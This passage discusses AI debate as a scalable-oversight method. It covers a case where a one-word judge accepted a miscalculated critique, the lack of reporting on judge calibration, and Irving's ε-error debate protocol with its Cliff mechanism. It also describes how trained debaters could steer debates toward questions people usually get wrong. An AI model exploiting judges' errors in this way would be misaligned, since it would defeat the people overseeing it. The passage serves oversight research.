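In one of the helpful cases, the program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. A weak critique tested the formula on several small networks and concluded that it fitted them, and the judge's confidence in the program was 59%. A strong critique used a network with two arms of length one, claiming that the right answer was 4 while the formula gave 6, and the judge's confidence dropped to zero.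 The right answer is 5, so the input did expose the faulty formula, but the critique's calculation was also wrong. (The first move reaches one end and the second returns to the centre, and from there it takes three more moves on average to reach the other end.) The judge answers with a single word, without working anything out, so it might have accepted an equally confident miscalculation about a correct program.

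This is why the judge's false rejection rate should appear beside the proposer's accuracy. Arcadia Alignment reports win rates, accuracy and a breakdown by question, but not the judge's calibration, its agreement with other judges, or its errors split by which answer is correct. When it repeated the experiments with other judges, adding a critic or a reply had broadly similar effects.

### Assuming that errors are rare

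Even repeated measurements of the judge only average over the arguments and questions that have come up so far. In a 2025 post for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Irving proposed a way to make debate safe against errors when we don't know which questions they affect. The proposal assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but makes no assumption about which ones.

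The proposal changes the rules of a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace some of the human answers that the debate relies on with any answers he chooses, but only for at most a fraction ε of all questions. Alice wins only if her argument holds whichever answers he replaces within that limit. If people's errors are that rare, a false claim can't win by relying on them, because Bob can replace them. This holds for debaters with unlimited ability, but Irving is less sure what happens with realistic ones.

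The protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start so that Bob can't choose his rejections to suit each moment. Cliff decides whether to reject each answer, and the protocol resets him every time so that he can't adapt. It also asks him about a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. But Cliff would have to work out his objections in advance.

Choosing the questions on which to measure ε is just as difficult. A person might err on 1% of the questions that people normally face. If trained debaters steer 40% of their debates to questions in that 1%, the person will be wrong in at least 40% of debates. An experimenter can read the debaters' transcripts to see which questions they reach, but has to do so again after more training. Determining which questions people normally face is harder.

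A commenter on the post asked how anyone would choose ε when many important questions have no known answer to compare with people's answers. The reply gave two options. For some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time could give more accurate answers, and comparing those with ordinary answers would give some idea of ε, if the right distribution of questions is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. The reply conceded that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by how high it can go before progress stops rather than by how often people are wrong.

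The commenter also worried that the rule might make many true claims impossible to defend. Suppose a million questions could come up, only a thousand of them are relevant to Alice's claim, and ε is 1%. Bob may reject up to 10,000 answers, enough to remove every one that supports Alice. She loses even though her claim is true and people answered all thousand questions correctly. A larger ε therefore protects against false acceptances but leads to more false rejections.
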